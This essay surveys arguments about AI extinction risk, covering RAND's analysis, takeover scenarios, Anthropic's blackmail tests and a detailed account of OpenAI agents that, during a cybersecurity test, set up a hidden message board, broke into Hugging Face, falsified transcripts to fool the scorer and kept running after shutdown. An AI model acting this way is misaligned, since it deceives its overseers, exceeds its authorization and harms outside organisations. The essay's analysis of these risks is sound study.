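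Today's AI is furthest from being able to keep running without people. The self-replicating robots that Soares imagines could do the maintenance, and he told CNN that they would in some sense be a new form of life. But nobody has built such robots yet, so for now an AI trying to survive would have good reason to keep people alive.

The need for an objective is more debatable. RAND researchers found extinction implausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it, but Critch and Tsimerman describe a future in which almost everyone dies even though nobody set out to kill them. In their story, robots gain legal rights and join the workforce in 2030, and they soon make up most of the world's consumers and voters. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops. Food runs short, and people protest but no longer have the money or votes to change anything. The machines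 treat violent protesters as pests and kill them. Most of the other humans starve within a few years.

RAND's finding is narrower than it sounds. It covers nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate heating but not the loss of the world's farmland, so the story doesn't contradict it. However, Critch and Tsimerman, unlike RAND, count the death of almost all humans as enough. If a few thousand people kept growing food on land that the machines didn't want, humanity would have survived by RAND's standard. Killing those people too might take an AI that wanted them gone.

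### One blow or unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection was that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that won control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

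Time makes an enormous difference to the arithmetic. A single attack has to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than 5,000. But suppose an AI is already in control, and the population shrinks by 5% a year because of fewer births, shorter lives or both. The number of years it takes to fall from 8 billion to 5,000 is

ln(8,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000) ÷ −ln(0.95) ≈ 279

At 1% a year, it would take about 1,420 years. Either decline would be long and miserable, but neither requires a weapon that can kill nearly everyone at once.

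So the objection rebuts most of RAND's argument that some people would survive. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle only if the AI gets one chance, because otherwise it could spend centuries looking for them. The AI could also build Geist's larger arsenal or produce the heat-trapping gases openly, since nobody could stop it.

The objection does much less to show that an AI could gain control in the first place. Rotterdam is a weak example because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and could have bombed more cities. An AI would need its own army, or people willing to fight for it. Three of RAND's requirements therefore also apply to gaining control: the AI has to control physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and eventually manage without them. The end of the war makes the comparison more worrying. The Dutch regained their freedom after five years because Germany's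 enemies still had armies elsewhere, but a world entirely under an AI's control would have no such allies.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is therefore good evidence that killing everyone is hard while people can still resist, but weak evidence about what happens if they can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps separate these two cases because it calls for separate explanations of the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. RAND's point about survivors is evidence about recovery, so it doesn't support a skeptic's argument that people won't lose control, which is a question about barriers.

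Two months after Vermeer's report, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, in which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) called loss of control an increasingly plausible risk that remained unaddressed. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the problem. They were writing about future systems, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, judged that current systems aren't capable of causing loss of control.

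### Would an AI in control want everyone dead?

An AI with unlimited time to kill everyone would still need a reason to do it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people, but he thinks human extinction is unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does, since on most views preventing a takeover that killed a quarter of humanity would be just as urgent as preventing one that killed 90%.

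In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back if runaway industrial growth were killing them as a side effect, unless they had lost all their power almost instantly. If he's right, the half-populated world that Greenblatt's view allows for wouldn't be very stable, because the AI would have to either leave people alone or defeat them.

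Both men are guessing at the motives of systems that nobody has built. Soares's default outcome requires an AI that doesn't care about people at all. An AI that cared even slightly might spare some of them, since a few million humans would need only a tiny share of a planet's resources, and a smaller share still if the AI could expand into space. But the survivors would depend entirely on the AI's continued goodwill.

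The two kinds of extinction also call for different precautions. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Fewer warheads and better surveillance would make it harder for an AI or a human to carry out a single devastating attack. They would be little use against an AI that already ran the governments responsible for both.

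## Do laboratory tests and real incidents supply the missing example?

The catastrophe stories all depend on systems that nobody has built, but existing AI systems sometimes misbehave, both in tests and in real use. These cases can show whether particular steps in the stories ever happen, though not how a superintelligence would act. Such evidence is closer to what Khlaaf and Xing wanted than another scenario would be.

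### From a boat race to blackmail

The boat-racing agent that Kovarik's group mentioned dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained it to play CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent went in circles because it had found a lagoon where the same three targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average. This was harmless because the agent could only steer a boat in a game.

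Newer models still cheat, even though they can read the rules they break, which the boat agent could not. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, put the rate of attempted cheating on tests at 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) looked for more harmful behavior in 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model manages email at a fictional company and has instructions to promote American industry. It reads that an executive called Kyle is having an extramarital affair and will shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.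 In a more extreme version, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would have saved him.

Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The percentages therefore show how models behave in this scenario, not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its boss.

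A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised the field of research into scheming, which it defined as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argued that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory to test. Herbert Terrace, for example, thought Nim, the chimpanzee he trained, was putting signs together into sentences, until recordings showed that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made.

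Something similar might explain the blackmail. In a story with a secret affair and a five o'clock deadline, blackmail is an obvious next scene, and a model trained on millions of stories may simply be writing it. A threatening email does the same harm whatever caused it, but the cause matters for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere. A model that is only finishing a story should behave well in less dramatic situations, whereas one that has come to value its own survival may not.

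Anthropic has a little evidence on whether Claude Opus 4 was only playing along. The model blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it thought it was in a test. This difference counts against playing along if what a model writes about its beliefs is a fair guide to them, but Summerfield's group would want a better reason to assume that it is.

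This study is less open to the charge of relying on anecdote, because its rates come from a hundred runs per model. But researchers still wrote the scenario. In July 2026, AI agents did something far more serious that nobody had scripted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, during a test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent (a model running with tools) gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do.

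Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw didn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave notes there. It asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. One agent that came across the notes wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

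Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the board, and that about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

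Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how the flags were generated, and another later confirmed that the method worked. Any agent could now produce the right answer to its task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they set out to deceive the scorer. They tried to swap the software they were attacking for an easier version, falsify their own records, and find out how the scorer worked. One agent with a large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all the assignments.

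Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

They targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might store records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could hold clues about the scorer. They got onto the internet through weaknesses in the software service, found passwords and access keys that people had left in public, and exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They never found a general way to fool the scorer.

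### What were the agents after?

Early accounts said the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The METR and Redwood investigators think most agents were more interested in the scorer. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be trying mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' records.

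These numbers are less reliable than they look. There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the classifying, and the investigators had little time to check its work. That model had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. But on either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the transcripts suggests that they aimed to harm Hugging Face or anybody else.

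The agents knew they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF means Hugging Face. Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third kept using stolen credentials but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Such hesitation was rare. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% joined in.

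The attack is also a real example of instrumental goals, which people had mostly illustrated with imaginary machines that calculate pi. Of the 100 agents sampled, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing resources, which nobody had asked them to gather. Both were useful for passing the test and would have been just as useful for almost any other goal.

Whether this was scheming depends on how the word is defined. The agents certainly tried to conceal things. At least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and in small trials about 7% managed to make one action look like another. But in every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. They discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which people at OpenAI could read, and didn't seem interested in falsifying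 it. A schemer of the kind Wiblin described, which seems obedient until nobody can turn it off, would be unlikely to write its plans where its developers could read them.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but the outside investigators found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These findings are hard to reconcile, though the two reports may cover different logs. If a company and its investigators can't easily agree on which records are genuine, spotting a careful deceiver would be much harder.

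Simple cheating doesn't explain the agents' cooperation either. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment. After others urged it on, it reasoned that its own prospects were poor anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI suspects that this cooperation grew out of training in which agents used an official tool to work together. If so, training gave them a habit that nobody intended, a bit like that of Dietterich's bug classifier, which had learned to look at bubbles.

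### Why nobody stopped it sooner

People did notice what the agents were doing, several times.

In May, agents in training runs were already leaving notes for each other in the same software service. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw agents doing so and using the notes. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, found that the agents had obtained administrator access, and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

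Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the people in charge of incident response didn't grasp the message board's significance at the time.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. In the meantime, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems, where staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

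This incident explains more convincingly than any of the takeover stories why people might fail to step in. On-call staff made a judgement that probably seemed reasonable, and a repair fixed the known problem but left the agents inclined to look for another. There was no dramatic vote like the one in *AI 2027*. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That's encouraging, although it's much easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened than for a new one.

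### How much of a complete example is now real?

The table compares the Hugging Face incident with the five details that a complete example of catastrophe has to supply.

| Detail | What happened | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the goal | Training sometimes rewarded cheating and probing | A goal that mattered beyond the test |
| Growth in capability | Agents shared discoveries and achieved more together than alone | AI systems building much more capable successors |
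| Route to physical power | Agents controlled other people's computers | Laboratories, factories, weapons or human helpers |
| Harm | Agents took credentials and private code | Deaths, or damage that people couldn't repair |
| Why nobody stops it | Staff missed warnings, and a repair failed within two days | Agents that people couldn't shut down once they understood |

OpenAI went back through its training records, so the evidence about where the goal came from is unusually good. In one case, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software by testing how it behaved. The agent found a way to copy the original instead, and training rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had strong reasons to get its objectives right but still rewarded the wrong thing, much as Taylor and colleagues had feared.

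The goal didn't last, however. Takeover stories need an AI that pursues a goal for months or years, and these agents were trying to pass a test. The nearest thing to a lasting goal was the work preserved on the board. When the agent that started it was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which took over the research and expanded it. A later wave of agents found the board after the attack was over and picked up some of its methods. So a project could continue after the agents that began it had stopped, but its aim was still to pass ExploitGym.

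None of the agents gained physical power or recruited human helpers, who are essential to Sable and to Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story. One agent had access to an email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It raised the concern that this might count as social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and asked the board for consent. According to Wijk and colleagues, ethical concerns stopped the agents from going ahead. This is only one case, but it's odd that agents willing to use stolen credentials wouldn't send an email asking for data. A skeptic could fairly cite it as a sign that training had instilled some restraint, though a pessimist could reply that the restraint was arbitrary.

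The harm was reversible, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems its agents had broken into. By 23 July, its staff had reported shutting down every workload using that family of models, but six days later they found another copy still running. People could still correct, restrain and switch off the agents, so this was more like a temporary lapse than a full loss of control.

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems couldn't cause loss of control but were improving at relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. The attack came five months later and is consistent with both points. The agents showed, to some degree, four of the five abilities that Axios had listed as necessary for loss of control, if a few days of planning counts as long-term planning. There is no good evidence that they had the fifth, resistance to shutdown. When Hugging Face cut off their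 access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait in case it was restored.

### How skeptics and others read the incident

Much of the public argument was about whether the AI had gone "rogue", a word the BBC used in its headline. On 25 July, Live Science published an article whose title denied that it had. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who discusses that article in *Going rogue*, calls the incident "the clearest warning shot so far" that AI may be nearing catastrophically dangerous levels.

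There are good reasons not to use the word. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, had turned off safeguards and had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was rather cautiously mapping out what it could do. But the agents had permission to attack one server, not another company, and their own reasoning shows that they understood the difference.

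Scott Alexander, in *The Hugging Face Incident*, considers the mitigating factors and still concludes that the incident was the kind of misalignment people had predicted. He cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes AI that misbehaves from AI that is truly rogue. That distinction seems useful. An AI that breaks rules to finish its assignment is misbehaving, but most people would call it rogue only if it kept going afterwards for its own purposes. By that standard, the Hugging Face agents were misbehaving, though on a very large scale.

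The incident didn't settle the argument about extinction. Guerrero-Saade, who understands computer attacks as well as anyone in this debate, was still dismissing the doomsday arguments two months later. His position is consistent, because someone can regard the attack as an alarming security failure without believing that it leads to everyone's death. The incident doesn't refute Khlaaf's point about nuclear facilities either, because the agents escaped through a service that could itself reach the internet, and an air-gapped facility has no such service.

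Forlini's complaint that the public had nothing specific to act on is weaker. OpenAI's report came out two weeks before the post she was criticising, and it described how staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. On-call staff made that decision, not the company's leaders, but the incident is close to the ignored warning she had asked to see.

Some people who already took the risk seriously were also surprised. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got badly wrong before the investigation began. One was the scale, since she had expected a few separate escapes or perhaps one agent with several helpers. She calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get. Calling it a major warning shot is reasonable, but whether it is the last depends on whether later systems will misbehave this visibly, and an incident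 in which the agents wrote everything down is weak evidence that they won't.

OpenAI describes the attack more calmly, as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. That combination may well be rare, but its parts seem less rare. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

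OpenAI's strongest evidence is a later experiment that repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers use. It found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. This supports skeptics who blame the test's artificial conditions, and it suggests that fairly ordinary precautions work on today's models. But a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once. One agent started the message board, another found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds of others then used both.

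## Why is it so hard to give a good example?

Real incidents illustrate some early steps of a catastrophe, but anyone who wants a complete example still has to invent the later ones. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk seriously but thinks nobody has a very good argument for or against it. He blames this on obstacles that would exist whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney". If he's right, a shortage of good examples is weak evidence about the danger. Some of the reasons people give for the shortage are much better than others.

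### Predicting a better player

The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors who tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Authors struggle to write convincing characters who are far cleverer than themselves. Nielsen applies this to catastrophe stories. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding that route didn't take superhuman intelligence, and a skeptic can reply that the story is about clever humans. Carrying out the plan may still take more than human ability, though. *AI 2027*, for example, describes a million robots being built each month, and no human manager could organise their production so quickly.

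The usual way round Vinge's problem is to compare humanity to a weak chess player. A club player who faces the former world champion Magnus Carlsen can't say which moves will beat him, because anyone who could predict all of Carlsen's moves would play as well as Carlsen. But he can be almost certain that he will lose. Chess ratings show how certain. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

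1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points a game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Carlsen's rating is about 2,840 and a decent club player's might be 1,600, so D is 1,240 and Carlsen should score about 0.999. The club player can hope for roughly one draw in 600 games.

People can sometimes predict a defeat without knowing how it will happen. But the club player is certain because of a huge record of past games, and there is no such record of humans against a superintelligence. Eric Xing, who heads the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, makes a related complaint in its essay *The RenAIssance*. He writes that the existential threat depends on AI "transcending" human intelligence, "a notion bereft of any clear metrics", and that microscopes and calculators already surpass people without frightening anyone.

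Chess also has fixed rules, and both players start with the same pieces. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with all the weapons, factories and power stations. Carlsen could play a beginner without his queen and still win, but he would probably lose to another grandmaster that way. Nobody knows how large humanity's head start is by comparison. A real conflict also has no fixed rules, which could help the AI because it might find moves that nobody knew were possible. And the comparison only applies if the AI is working against people, which skeptics of misalignment doubt.

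Steven Pinker also objects that any intelligent system is limited because some knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument relies only on the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects later models to keep improving until one is more intelligent than people. This is a good answer to Pinker's doubts about ranking minds, but it doesn't address how much a very intelligent system could do without experiments.

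Nielsen gives a rough guide to when thinking alone can lead to a discovery. Even a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on accidents of evolution. But where people already have an accurate theory of a subject, thinking can be enough. The inventors of public-key cryptography, for example, found something new that was implicit in existing ideas about computation. Success at chess is therefore probably a better guide to an AI's skill at mathematics than to its skill at designing a disease.

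Some limits apply to any mind, however intelligent. A superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics or change RAND's arithmetic about survivors.

Xing told CNN that "handwaving" was no basis for legislation. That criticism could also apply to the chess analogy, which gives officials nothing to measure. METR's time horizons are a step towards a rating, although they compare AI with people at software tasks, not at seizing power.

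### What each detail costs

Someone who asks "how, exactly?" wants details, and every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The conjunction rule states that several things together can never be likelier than any one of them. To find the probability of a whole story, multiply the probabilities of its steps, each one given that the earlier steps have happened. A story with eight steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of

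0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Every step is likely, but the story is probably false. At 90% a step the total is 43%, and even at 95% it is only 66%. A storyteller may not notice the cost, since psychologists have found that people often judge a more detailed story to be the likelier one.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk as an example of this kind of reasoning. In 2021 Carlsmith gave probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to six conditions, such as whether people will be able to build sufficiently capable AI by 2070. Their product is about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His conditions are much broader than the steps of a story. They don't specify whether the AI uses robots or a disease, so he doesn't have to multiply by the chance that it chooses robots.

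Multiplying the steps' individual probabilities can also give an answer that is too low, because later steps are often more likely once the earlier ones have happened. For example, an AI that had already deceived its developers for a year would probably be good at deceiving regulators too.

### Ten routes instead of one

In the standard story of AI catastrophe, researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, agrees with critics that this story has too many "burdensome details". He replies that there are other routes, any one of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

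He lists alternatives for each stage. An AI might not need to escape, because its owners could release it to beat a competitor, to commit a crime or because they thought it deserved freedom. Or it could officially remain an adviser, but one that had always been right, so nobody would risk their job by rejecting its advice. Combining the alternatives produces unfamiliar stories. In one, many fairly weak AIs attack early, with little hope of success, because each expects a rival to become stronger if it waits. In another, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI until it is too powerful for society to stop, while the AI quietly sabotages everyone else's AI projects.

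If there are ten independent routes and each has a 5% chance, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. Somebody can consider every individual story unlikely and still have good reason to worry.

The routes may not be independent. Suppose all ten require companies to be able to build superintelligence, which has a 10% chance, and each route then has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is 10% of 40%, or about 4%. Fifty such routes would give about 9%, and no number of them could take the total above 10%.

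Like Benthall, the computer scientist Cal Newport attacks a shared premise of this kind. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. Another story would not answer his objection, but evidence about what AI can do might.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) partly answers this by arguing that AI could outperform people at science and engineering in several ways. Greater speed or greater mathematical ability might be enough. But the argument assumes an AI that can already do science and engineering in general, so these advantages also depend on a shared premise.

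Sotala argues that an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe. It might only need to be extremely good at one dangerous thing, such as hacking or manipulating people. But he counts any disaster that kills ten million people or more as a catastrophe, and he thinks one could make later disasters more likely by throwing the world into turmoil. His list of routes is long partly because it includes these smaller catastrophes, and a skeptic who asked how AI could kill everyone may not accept them.

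Skeptics also look for conditions that different extinction scenarios share. An essay in Noema applies the point about checkpoints to any path to extinction from rogue AI, and RAND's four requirements work in much the same way.

Nate Soares thinks this approach gets the problem backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and survival requires avoiding all of them. If survival required eight steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the calculation above would give an 83% chance of ruin.

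Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* also describes ways humanity could survive, but only one of its four stories has to come true. Either technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban it, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people reliably catch and disable the dangerous systems. If each story has a 50% chance once the others have failed, the chance of ruin is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of ruin is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

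A commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* calls the contrast a false dichotomy, because the same outcome can be written either way. Both sides therefore have to argue about the probabilities, and about which steps depend on the same thing, rather than count the "ands" and "ors".

### Is a precise story an unlikely one?

In CNA's commentary, Toby Walsh lists five ways AI might kill everyone:

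1. a method that people aren't intelligent enough to imagine
2. the paperclip maximiser
3. a biological weapon
4. a nuclear war
5. other humans, after AI has damaged society

He orders them roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and argues that this is also the order from least to most probable. This is consistent with the conjunction rule, which applies only when one story is the other plus a detail. "AI kills everyone with a disease" can't be likelier than "AI kills everyone", but it can easily be likelier than "AI turns everyone into paperclips".

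Walsh's last scenario is less precise than its place in the list suggests. AI causes job losses, spreads misinformation, divides voters and replaces friendships with fake companions, until society can no longer support human life. The early steps are easy to picture because some are already happening, but the ending is as vague as anything in the paperclip story. Walsh doesn't explain why a divided country with high unemployment would stop growing food. Even if he is right that this is the most likely kind of harm, it may not be the most likely route to extinction.

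### Refuting one story after another

Suppose someone describes a catastrophe in which a superintelligent AI builds microscopic diamond factories, and a chemist explains why the factories wouldn't work. The person then suggests a disease instead. When a biologist doubts the disease, the person switches to robots or replies that the details never mattered.

Skeptics understandably see this as evasion. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs advises against ever debating AI "doomers" or AI company employees because, it says, they use ambiguous terms, wait for an objection, and then reinterpret their words to make the objection look unreasonable. People who meant a story only as an illustration are just as frustrated when someone refutes it and thinks that settles the matter.

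Both reactions make some sense. If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, ruling one out lowers the total chance only from 40% to 37%. But the skeptic also learns how good the storyteller is at finding routes. Suppose a skeptic starts out thinking it equally likely that half of all such stories would survive expert criticism and that only one in twenty would. Five failures in a row would have a 3% chance in the first case and a 77% chance in the second, so the skeptic should then give the first only about a 4% chance of being true.

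A storyteller could reply that these stories fail because humans wrote them, just as Carlsen would see through most plans a club player suggested. That's consistent, but it means that convincing stories can't count as evidence for the danger if failed ones don't count against it.

Some refutations assume a precaution that somebody would still have to take. A skeptic might say that nobody would let an AI command a robot army, but that holds only if somebody makes sure of it. A precaution against one disaster can also make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted organisations, which might keep them from terrorists but could also help a small group concentrate power. Spreading AI more widely would reduce that danger but bring back the risk of terrorists using it.

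### Plans that are too good to publish

A convincing example can be an information hazard, which is true information that could lead to harm if it spread, such as a workable plan for an attack. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". He understood the frustration but thinks people should celebrate the vagueness. Critics can easily dismiss the claim that an AI might one day find a cheap way to make antimatter bombs. They couldn't dismiss the claim if it came with working instructions, but publishing those would let anyone follow them.

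Nielsen adds that a convincing argument that a disaster will happen might prevent it. If somebody had publicly proved around 1940 that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. This gives writers a reason to make the danger convincing, even though they also have a reason not to describe it too well.

This justifies leaving out some details, but not the whole story. Of the five details a complete example needs, mainly the route to physical power and the harm itself could help an attacker. Nobody could build a weapon from an account of where an AI's goal came from, or of why a committee ignored a warning. A writer could also show the dangerous parts to a few experts in confidence and let them report whether the plan would work. Security researchers do something similar when they tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public.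 Without a check like that, a skeptic can't tell whether a writer who withholds a plan actually has one.

Nielsen suggests a way to discuss the danger without describing a specific plan. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month could build a device that destroys the world. The answer depends on physics and today's technology, not on AI. Whether a superintelligence could find such a "recipe for ruin" matters only if one might exist.

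Many people can't conceive of such a recipe, but quite a few of the imaginative scientists Nielsen has spoken to find one plausible. He discusses Kurt Vonnegut's fictional ice-nine, a form of water that freezes any ordinary water it touches. Some people argue that if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed in the oceans by chance long ago. Nielsen thinks this argument makes accidental formation unlikely but is much weaker evidence that nobody could design ice-nine. The oracle clarifies what people disagree about, but it gives a skeptic who thinks the answer is no nothing to check.

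### No smaller disaster to point to

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people in 2023, that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics and nuclear war are much easier to illustrate, because a writer can start with a real event and imagine a worse one. COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, and the Black Death killed more than a third of Europe's population. American nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945, and Walsh notes that the world has come close to nuclear war by mistake several times in the past 50 years. None of this proves that a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause extinction.

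The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear attack are evidence about how likely one is. If the chance had been above about 3.6% a year, the world would have had less than a 5% chance of going that long without one. People have never lived alongside a superintelligence, so their survival so far puts no such limit on the risk from one.

Jake Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) criticizes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for lacking precedent. Hubinger is Anthropic's head of alignment science, so most non-technical people will assume his number is an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Other well-known estimates have the same weakness. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's up to 20%, and a 25%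 chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Talking Points Memo links the habit of giving such estimates to venture capital, where investors fund ten extravagant plans because one of them might work.

AI Impacts counts expert opinion as general evidence of the risk, separate from any particular scenario. In its large survey, the median machine-learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5% to 10%. That is a reason to take the question seriously, but Gold's objection applies here too, because building AI doesn't give researchers experience in predicting extinctions.

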